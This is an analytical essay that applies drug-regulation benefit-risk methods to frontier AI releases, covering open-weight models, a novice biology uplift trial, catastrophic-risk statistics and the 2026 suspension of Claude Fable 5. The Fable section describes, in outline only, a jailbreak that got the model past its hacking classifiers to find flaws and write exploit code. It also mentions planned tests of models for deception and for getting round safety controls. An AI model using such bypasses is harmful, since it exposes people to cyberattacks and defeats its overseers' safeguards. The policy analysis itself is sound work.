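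Irreversibility also undermines one of the most useful parts of the drug regulators' format. In EMA's table for vandetanib, the last column linked each doubt to a further study or a restriction on the drug's use. FDA's accelerated approval similarly relies on being able to remove a drug if later evidence is disappointing. The developer of an open model can still run more studies, but it can't respond to the results by restricting who uses the model.

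Most safeguards also have to be in the model itself. The most promising one is to limit the hazardous material in the training data, because an attacker cannot easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. The evidence from gpt-oss is mixed. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of its training data and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction, so the reduction seems to have made little difference. The worst-case test also reflects only the methods that OpenAI had in 2025, and attackers may later apply better tools and data to the same weights.

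Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because the company could do so little after release. This makes some sense, since a rival's open weights are permanent too, and Kimi K2 would still have been available if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss. But for the same reason, any open model that advances the frontier permanently raises the baseline that later developers use to excuse their own releases.

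### What has changed since the 2024 report

In the chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence, be ready to respond quickly, and keep the option of restricting some kinds of model later. NTIA recognised that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arise only after the models were public. Drug regulators avoid this problem by requiring companies to produce evidence before they can sell a drug.

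Supporters of open models think the burden of proof should stay where NTIA left it. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions should be a last resort and should require confident evidence. It also points out that safety standards are mostly based on the practices of closed developers, which can follow them more easily because they keep control of their models. Openness has substantial benefits, some of which are hard to get any other way. Outside researchers can inspect an open model directly, hospitals can run one without sending patients' data to another company, and defenders can adapt one to protect their own systems.

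Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent proposal in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, a developer of open models. They report that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They propose a wider safety margin, so that an open model triggers concern somewhat earlier than a closed one, where filters and restricted access reduce part of the risk. They would set the margin according to where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could cope.

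The framework covers only open models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of the most advanced models. This spares smaller projects a heavy burden, but a model covered this year could fall outside the framework next year because closed models have improved, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* states that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed considerably, citing the gpt-oss biology results. Those results date from August 2025 and concern a single test, so they can't show how large the gap is now. But a narrow gap would weaken the claim that a new open model adds little, at least when it is compared with other open models, because a developer near the frontier is more likely to advance it.

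Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. OpenAI's two questions could then have conflicting answers. Its threshold would count against releasing an open model at High, but the comparison with rivals might show that the release added nothing because someone else had already published such a model. The Preparedness Framework would then let OpenAI relax its requirements if it kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which is hard to do when anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

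## Biological weapons risk: what a trial can and cannot show

OpenAI judged gpt-oss largely by how well it answered biology questions. The more important question is whether an untrained person could do more in a laboratory with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in a randomised trial like those that drug companies run. About half of the 153 novices had access to leading AI models and the internet, and the others had the internet alone. The two groups did about equally well on the main measure.

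That result can go straight into an effects table, with its comparator and count of successes. But developers most fear an epidemic, which is many steps away from a student's work in a laboratory, and no trial can measure how likely one is.

### The novice trial

The participants were mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They all took a four-hour course on using AI, and then an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Together the tasks modelled the construction of a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus they made is not known to cause disease.

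Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. For each task, they got a goal, a list of supplies that included irrelevant items, and as many attempts as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that usually block dangerous biology answers. The researchers blocked the internet group from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

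The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues also registered their main outcome before the trial began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. In the format of EMA's effects table, the result looks like this:

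| Effect | Short description | Unit | Internet alone | Internet and AI | Uncertainties and strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices complete the core laboratory sequence | All three core tasks within eight weeks, judged without knowledge of the group | % | 6.6 | 5.2 | Only nine successes in total; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62); mid-2025 models; surrogate for harm |

Five people succeeded with the internet alone and four with AI, equivalent to 66 and 52 successes per 1,000 novices. But the interval for the ratio corresponds to a range from about 50 fewer successes per 1,000 with AI to about 107 more. A developer that would accept at most 30 extra successes per 1,000, as in the invented example used for gpt-oss, could not tell from this trial whether its model was within the limit.

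The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

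Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, which used human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 for a typical single task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and by 1.32 for the whole core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

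These estimates are weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose the method after the trial. A regulator would probably reject such an analysis as proof that a drug worked. But regulators can act on much weaker evidence of harm, as they did when natalizumab came off the market after three cases of brain infection. For a model that might help people build weapons, a likely but unproven increase of about 40% belongs in the uncertainty column.

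It is also unclear why AI helped so little. The models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and supplies. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements better than text does. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and many may not have known how to get good answers. Depending on the cause, better models or more practice using them could change the result.

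Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. The participants used models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced. GPT-5, one of the newest, came out on day 28 of the trial. Regulators can rely on a drug trial's result for years because the drug stays the same during and after the trial, but a result like this one starts to go out of date before the researchers can publish it.

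### From the laboratory to an epidemic

For vandetanib, it was doubtful whether slower tumour growth led to longer life. In a trial of biological weapons risk, the measured outcome is much further removed from the feared harm.

| Step | What the trial tells us |
|---|---|
| Someone decides to cause mass harm | Nothing; the participants were paid volunteers |
| That person gets useful answers from a model | Little; the researchers used models without safety classifiers |
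| They obtain a laboratory and supplies | Nothing; the researchers provided both |
| They learn the basic techniques | A direct measurement, on separate and partly simplified tasks |
| They combine the techniques into one project | Nothing; no one had to run the whole process from start to finish |
| They work with a dangerous agent, and nobody stops them | Nothing |
| The agent reaches people and spreads | Nothing |
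| Health authorities fail to contain it | Nothing |

Most of the steps the trial left out are obstacles, so the share of novices who completed the core sequence greatly overstates the share who could cause an epidemic. But a release decision depends on how much AI changes the chance of success, and AI might help at several steps. If AI multiplied the chance by 1.42 at each of five independent steps, it would multiply the overall chance by 5.8. If the multiplier were at the lower end of its interval at every step, AI would cut the overall chance to about a fifth, and at the upper end, AI would raise it 123-fold.

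The steps are probably not independent, since people who are good at one laboratory task tend to be good at others. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks was slightly lower than the estimate for one typical task. Multiplying the effects across steps can therefore exaggerate the total, but it also shows how quickly a modest uncertainty about one step can grow.

The trial also provides little evidence about people with training. Experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, which novices may not do. AI might therefore help a trained biologist more than it helped these students, and no trial supports Anthropic's estimates for well-resourced groups.

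### What zero cases can prove

Drug regulators often have to interpret a trial in which a feared side effect never occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note for surgeons, explains a rule for this case that the statistician Hanley described in 1983. If none of n patients has the event, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/n.

The rule follows from the chance that no patient in the trial is harmed. If each of n patients has a probability p of harm, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. It falls to 5% when pn is about 3. With 1,500 patients and no cases, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/1,500, or 1 in 500. A harm rarer than that would have had more than a 5% chance of going unseen.

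Natalizumab turned out to cause a brain infection in about 1.5 patients in 1,000 on average. A trial of 1,500 patients would have had no cases about one time in ten. To rule out a harm that affects 1 patient in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 patients without a case, which is why regulators rely on monitoring after approval.

For an epidemic, we would count years rather than patients. To rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 in the same way, we would need 300,000 years without an epidemic. Four years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about one in two, and even that assumes that the risk stays the same while the models change. For almost any catastrophe that people worry about, the fact that it hasn't happened yet is very weak evidence that it is unlikely.

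The rule is more useful for smaller events that developers can count. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 randomly chosen conversations with a model and found none that gave real help with a weapon. They could conclude that fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations give such help. If the model had a billion conversations a month, up to 100,000 of them could still be dangerous. This result would not directly measure the risk of an epidemic, but the developer would know how many dangerous conversations it might be missing.

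Using the upper bound as the risk in a benefit-risk calculation, as a precaution, can backfire, according to Winkler, Smith and Fryback in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. They write that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose one drug has caused no harm in 300 patients and another has harmed 5 in 1,000. The upper bound for the first is 1 in 100, which is higher than the second drug's observed rate, so a calculation that uses it will favour the second drug, even if everything known about similar drugs suggests that the first is safer.

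Winkler and colleagues recommend starting from all available background knowledge and updating it with the new data. That works well if there are similar drugs to learn from. For AI-assisted epidemics, the background knowledge is mostly expert opinion, so the estimate will depend heavily on whose opinion the assessor uses.

### How an expected value hides the problem

The obvious way to fit a rare catastrophe into an effects table is to multiply its probability by its size. If a release adds a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills ten million people, somewhat more than the reported deaths from Covid-19, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. That looks like an ordinary entry, which an assessor could set against lives saved.

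Nobody could defend a chance of 1 in 100,000 against someone who preferred 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million. The table below shows the results if the true chance is 100 times higher or lower. It also values each life lost at about $10 million, the figure the US government generally uses for safety rules, according to Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school.

| Added chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Value at $10 million per life |
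|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | $100 billion |

If the model's other effects add up to a net benefit of $5 billion a year, the assessor should approve the model in the first two rows and reject it in the third. The measured benefits, the trial result and the other harms are the same in every row, so the decision changes only because of the guess about the epidemic.

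The natalizumab assessors also worried about a rare harm, a brain infection, but they knew its rate fairly well. The top of the 95% interval for the rate was only 1.4 times the bottom. They mainly disagreed about how bad each case was. Almost everyone agrees that an AI-assisted epidemic would be terrible, but people disagree about how likely one is.

An assessor can at least work backwards from the benefit to the largest risk it would offset, as Nixon and colleagues did for natalizumab. At $10 million per life, an event that killed ten million people would cost $100 trillion, so a benefit of $5 billion a year would offset an added chance of such an event of up to 1 in 20,000 a year. The assessor then has to judge whether the real added chance is above or below 1 in 20,000, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

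Even this may be too hard. A yearly chance of 1 in 20,000 is about 1 in 2,000 per decade. Anthropic's August estimate of the general danger from new biological weapons ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, so it does not show whether the danger is above or below that figure.

### Numerical limits

Other industries deal with rare disasters by setting a risk limit in advance. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this. A company with a fixed limit cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. If the limits for different threats use the same unit, such as expected deaths, the company can also see whether it is spending too much on preventing one threat and too little on another.

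Many industries set an upper limit on risk, above which an activity is unacceptable, and a lower limit, below which nobody needs to reduce the risk further. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. British nuclear regulators put the lower limit for a member of the public at a 1 in a million chance of death a year, a hundredth of the upper limit.

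The result depends heavily on whether the limit caps the risk to each individual or the chance of many deaths at once. Here are three limits applied to a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of ten million deaths.

| Limit | What it allows | The example |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear limit for an individual, per plant | A risk of death below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable | The average person's risk is about 1 in 80 million, so it passes easily |
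| Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, in various industries and countries | Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 billion a year | It is more likely than any of these limits allow, and would kill 10,000 times as many people |
| Dutch nuclear limit for large accidents | The allowed chance falls with the square of the number of deaths | The formula would allow about 1 in 100 million billion a year, so it fails |

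The Dutch limit reflects a judgment that one accident with 1,000 deaths is worse than 100 accidents with 10 deaths each. People who share this view would want a very strict limit for epidemics. But the formula was surely not designed for ten million deaths. No evidence could ever show that an activity met the resulting limit of 1 in 100 million billion, so the rule would either ban everything or be ignored.

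Whoever sets a risk limit also has to decide which risks and what period it covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three kinds of accident, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer with separate limits for biology, hacking and misaligned models could stay under each one while the total risk grew. A limit on harm within 12 months would fit a company's planning cycle, but Koessler and colleagues note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop.

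The most serious weakness is that the company that wants to release the model is likely to be the one estimating its risk. If honest experts can disagree by a factor of 100, a company could usually find a respectable estimate below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the total, and having regulators check the result. They also want companies to collect data on near misses and small incidents, which happen often enough to be counted. For now, they think such limits should inform decisions but not determine them.

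### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

AI developers avoid the estimate by asking what a model can do, which is much easier to test. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High in biology and chemistry, its threshold for meaningful help to novices. Anthropic says its models remain below its threshold for new biological weapons.

These thresholds are surrogate endpoints, and Hong and colleagues came close to testing whether the surrogate is valid. They point out that leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, yet access to the models made little difference to what novices could do. If this pattern holds, high test scores overstate the danger from novices, and developers are being stricter than the evidence justifies. But a single trial cannot show how the link between scores and real help changes as models improve. Researchers would need to repeat it with later models, using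 the same tasks and more people, and check whether novices succeed more often with higher-scoring models.

A capability threshold also leaves out many things that affect risk, such as how many people want to build a weapon and how well society could respond. Koessler and colleagues argue that developers have mostly asked whether a dangerous ability could cause a catastrophe rather than how likely it is to, which can make thresholds too restrictive. They suggest using numerical limits on risk to set the thresholds. This would still rely on an unreliable risk estimate, but the company would make it before it had a finished model to sell, when it had less reason to skew it.

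That advantage lasts only as long as the company keeps the threshold unchanged, and Anthropic has already reworded its threshold for new weapons.

### Fat tails

Calculating an expected value also assumes that we know roughly how quickly disasters become rarer as they become larger. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) that we often don't know this.

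A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of very large disasters falls faster than their size grows, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. In this invented example, each row describes a disaster ten times larger than the one above. The larger disaster is 100 times less likely with the thin tail, but only 5 times less likely with the fat tail.

| Deaths | Chance, thin tail | Expected deaths | Chance, fat tail | Expected deaths |
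|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 500 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 1 in 2,500 | 40 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1 in 12,500 | 80 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 62,500 | 160 |

If the tail is thin, the smallest disaster accounts for 90% of the expected deaths, so an assessor can safely ignore the biggest ones. If the tail is fat, the biggest disaster accounts for more than half, and a table that left it out would be badly wrong. The two tails are the same for disasters common enough to observe, so we may not be able to determine which tail we face from data about small incidents.

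Weitzman argued that ignorance can itself fatten the tail of a risk distribution. Suppose an assessor's model of the threat gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of an epidemic, but she thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 9,200, so her doubt about the model multiplies the expected deaths by about eleven.

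This is awkward for the EMA's assessors, who judge the balance of benefits and risks before adjusting for uncertainty. For most drugs that adjustment corrects the initial judgment, but for biological weapons risk it determines almost the entire result.

Weitzman argued that under some conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite, so an ordinary cost-benefit calculation breaks down. He put the burden of proof on whoever carries out the ordinary calculation. William Nordhaus replied that this "Dismal Theorem" holds only in certain circumstances, in particular where the probability distribution has fat tails and people are strongly averse to risk. An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so its expected death toll is always finite. The infinite result is therefore a poor guide to a release decision, but the answer can still depend mostly on the part of the distribution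 that nobody has observed.

### How much extinction risk could growth justify?

The worst outcome in the tail is human extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. He supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the historical US rate, but also has a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year of use. He describes these risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to see what the answer depends on.

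In his simplest model, society should keep using AI as long as v < g/δ. Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For Americans today, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, they value life more relative to extra consumption, so v rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

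How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. Then v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption compared with today, and v reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is about one in three. Jones found this surprising, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research.

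When γ is 2, welfare is bounded above and v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. Society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should never start, whatever the value of γ.

Jones also considers a one-off gamble, in which the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth taking. In the columns with longer lives, AI also halves the death rate, so life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years.

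| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because people's utility is already close to its upper limit. Longer lives justify much more risk, since they are measured in the same units as the harm. An assessor could likewise weigh the deaths an AI model prevents by speeding up vaccine development against the deaths its misuse causes, without putting a price on a life.

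The results also depend on how much weight society gives the future. With infinite consumption and a γ of 3, giving it more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because many more people then get to enjoy the longer lives. All these figures come from the working paper version of *The AI Dilemma*, which a journal published a year later (Jones, 2024).

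The cutoffs apply to AI as a whole, but a company decides about one model at a time. When the gain and the risk are both small, γ hardly matters, and a release is worthwhile if the gain exceeds v times the risk. With v at 6, a release that adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction is worthwhile if it permanently raises consumption by more than 6 parts in 100,000, or about $2.40 a year for the average American.

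Many people would find that price far too low, partly because Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider the first much worse, which would reduce the acceptable risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. In Jones's baseline case, it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even without counting future generations. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged slightly over 8%, as Gilson reports. In about a third of them, the best amount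 was nothing, because the risk was negligible or the spending would have done little good.

The 1% risk is an assumption here too, but the result matters for the template. An assessment that compares only release and withholding would omit what may be the best option, which is to release the model later and spend much more on making it safe.

### A row in the table or a limit outside it?

Assessors can include a catastrophic harm in a benefit-risk assessment in two ways. They can give it a row in the effects table, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh it, or they can set a limit that applies before anyone looks at the table and that no benefit can override.

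Every release carries some risk of catastrophe, however small, so a limit of zero would forbid all releases. Any workable limit therefore allows some chance of disaster in exchange for some benefit. With a row in the benefit-risk table, the assessor must state both the chance and the benefit. The assessor can also credit a model for preventing catastrophes, for example by helping researchers detect epidemics early. Under a simple limit on added danger, such a model could fail even if it made the world safer overall.

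A row also treats similar risks alike, which a fixed limit may not. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, a model with almost no uses would pass at a risk of 1 in 110,000, while one that could cure a major disease would fail at 1 in 90,000. Given how uncertain the estimates are, that difference in risk would be meaningless.

One argument for a fixed limit on risk is that the evidence is uneven. A model's benefits become easier to measure as people use it, while the chance of an epidemic remains a guess. If both go into the same calculation, whoever makes the guess controls the result, and that person usually works for the company. A fixed limit still depends on a guess, but it removes the temptation to accept more danger because the product is exciting or profitable.

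Fairness is another reason. Most of the people who die in an epidemic will never have used the model or agreed to the risk. Adding up benefits and harms across everyone implies that enough convenience for a billion users could justify those deaths, which many moral views reject. Governments follow a similar principle when they limit the risk that a nuclear plant may impose on its neighbours.

A break-even chance, such as 1 in 20,000 for a model worth $5 billion a year, is itself a kind of limit. Unlike a fixed limit, it rises with the benefit, so a model worth $50 billion a year could carry a chance of 1 in 2,000. Koessler and colleagues suggest a way to combine the two approaches: regulators should always consider benefits when setting a limit, but common guidance elsewhere is not to consider them when applying it. A regulator could therefore set a higher limit for AI in general because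 of its expected benefits, then refuse to raise it for any particular model.

This arrangement seems better than either approach alone. The catastrophic risk would have a fixed upper limit, and any risk below that limit would still appear as a row in the table, with a range and a break-even figure instead of a single number. The company would have to show that the benefits justify the remaining risk and that it had reduced that risk as far as practicable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set such limits because regulators have more legitimacy than companies, whose mistakes would mostly harm other people.

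Even then, a decision may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 a year and experts put a model's added risk anywhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. The company can release the model if critics must prove that it exceeds the limit, because they won't be able to. If the company must instead prove that the model is below the limit, it will also fail, and will have to wait, add safeguards or restrict access. Drug law puts the burden on the company, but a drug company can meet it by running a larger trial.

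## Claude Fable 5: suspension, return and proposals for outside approval

In June 2026 the US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, forcing Fable 5 out of use three days after its launch. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict one of its models. Fable 5 returned 19 days later with stricter filters. The government published no assessment with either the order or the decision to allow Fable 5's return. That summer, the heads of several AI companies proposed that an outside body test models before release.

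### From launch to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of its Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main safeguard, a set of classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the filter would still reach nothing dangerous. It knew this would frustrate users, but accepted that in order to offer the model's other abilities widely.

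Anthropic had also let the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers attack the safeguards before launch. Together with Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours on this and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that unlocks a wide range of hacking help.

The government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

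The concern turned out to come from researchers at Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. They had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

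On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, though Anthropic gave no figure for this.

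### An export control used as a recall

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers from press reports that the Commerce Department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular buyers, but this order applied to every foreigner in the world, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also knows of no earlier case in which the US used export controls this way.

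An export control is a strange tool for this kind of problem. The FDA takes a drug off the market because its harms exceed its benefits for the people who take it. The Fable order instead divided users by citizenship. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a hospital in Germany lost access. Foreign intelligence services may well be the most dangerous users, which would explain the choice, but the government didn't give that reason.

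It also didn't say why it had picked Anthropic. The Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling it out. The available facts don't show whether it was. As Just Security points out, the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what steps would remove it, and whether other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

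### What made it dangerous, and what made it safe again?

After Fable 5 returned, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that nobody knows what made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. It makes the same complaint about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI reportedly delayed at the White House's request. Cato opposes an FDA for AI but argues that the government's improvised process may be worse. An agency set up by Congress would have to tie its decisions to specific risks, publish its reasons, and allow criticism and appeal, whereas Anthropic got its models back through private talks.

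Almost all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play down the problem. Anthropic says the government at first gave it only verbal evidence. The main independent check was by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, which tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the new classifier alone doesn't explain why the government changed its mind. Readers cannot check Anthropic's account because CAISI's results are not public. The Center for AI Safety reports that earlier in June officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

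The government's public explanation was short. Fortune (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the two weeks of work were to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. "Alignment" could refer to the classifier, Anthropic's promises of cooperation, or something else.

A drug assessment report has a place for each of the missing answers. The table uses lines from the FDA and EMA formats.

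| Line in a drug assessment | What it would have recorded | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Approved use | Which users and tasks the decision covered | A ban on foreign nationals, which ended for Fable 5 on 30 June |
| Comparator | What an attacker could do without Fable 5 | Anthropic's tests of other models; nothing from the government |
| Frequency of the harm | How often the bypass worked before and after the change | Blocked in over 99% of cases afterwards; no figure for before |
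| Severity of the harm | What an attacker could achieve with the answers | "Routine defensive cybersecurity work", according to Anthropic; the government's view is unknown |
| Favourable effects | What users lost while the model was off, and lose now when it blocks harmless work | No figure |
| Uncertainty | How likely a wider bypass is | Nobody had found one, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will |
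| Conclusions and reasons | Why the balance was negative on 12 June and positive on 30 June | "Alignment" with US interests |
| Conditions | What Anthropic had to do, and by when | Four commitments by Anthropic; no statement of which ones the government required |

The comparator line would have helped the most. If the government compared Fable 5 with other models on sale, and Anthropic's tests were sound, the bypass added almost nothing and there was little reason for a ban. If it compared Fable 5 with a version that nobody could bypass, any jailbreak would justify a ban. Anthropic warned that this second standard would halt nearly every new release, since no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks. The government may also have accepted that this bypass was minor but feared that a worse one would follow. Each of these positions implies a different rule for the next model.

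Keeping the technique secret made sense, since people could have copied it while Anthropic was still working on a fix. But the Commerce Department could have published the comparator, the severity rating and the conditions for return without describing the prompt. When natalizumab returned to the US market, doctors and patients at least knew that it had been suspended because of a brain infection and what the restrictions were.

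The table also contains a side effect that drug assessors would have measured. If Fable 5 receives a million harmless coding requests a day and the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 1% of them, another 10,000 requests a day go to Opus 4.8. These users still get an answer, so they lose only the difference between the two models' answers. This is like moving a patient to an older drug, which is much less harmful than withholding treatment. The loss may be tiny for a simple bug and large for a difficult one, so assessors could not estimate it from the number of flagged requests alone.

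Anthropic's proposed remedy is a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

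The first criterion is in effect a comparator, and Amazon's bypass would score low on it. The bypass might score high on the third, since by Anthropic's account the technique consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The overall rating would then depend on the weight of each criterion, as it did for natalizumab, and Anthropic had not published any weights. The scale also omits what users would lose if a company withdrew its model.

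### Who would decide

Several proposals from 2026 would replace this kind of improvisation with regular testing. They differ mostly in who does the testing and whether the tester can stop a release.

OpenAI's proposal was the weakest. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a model. Most of what the plan needs to work, including defined thresholds and institutions to assess models, does not exist yet.

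Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further on 14 July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. The AI industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts. The body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as "frontier", and test those models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, for deception, and for attempts to get round safety controls. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and in time write secret ones that companies could not train their models to pass.

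Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) instead gives the period as at least 30 days. The difference matters because "up to" would let a company submit its model a day before launch. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to go on sale in the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to be running before the end of the year. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan to varying degrees.

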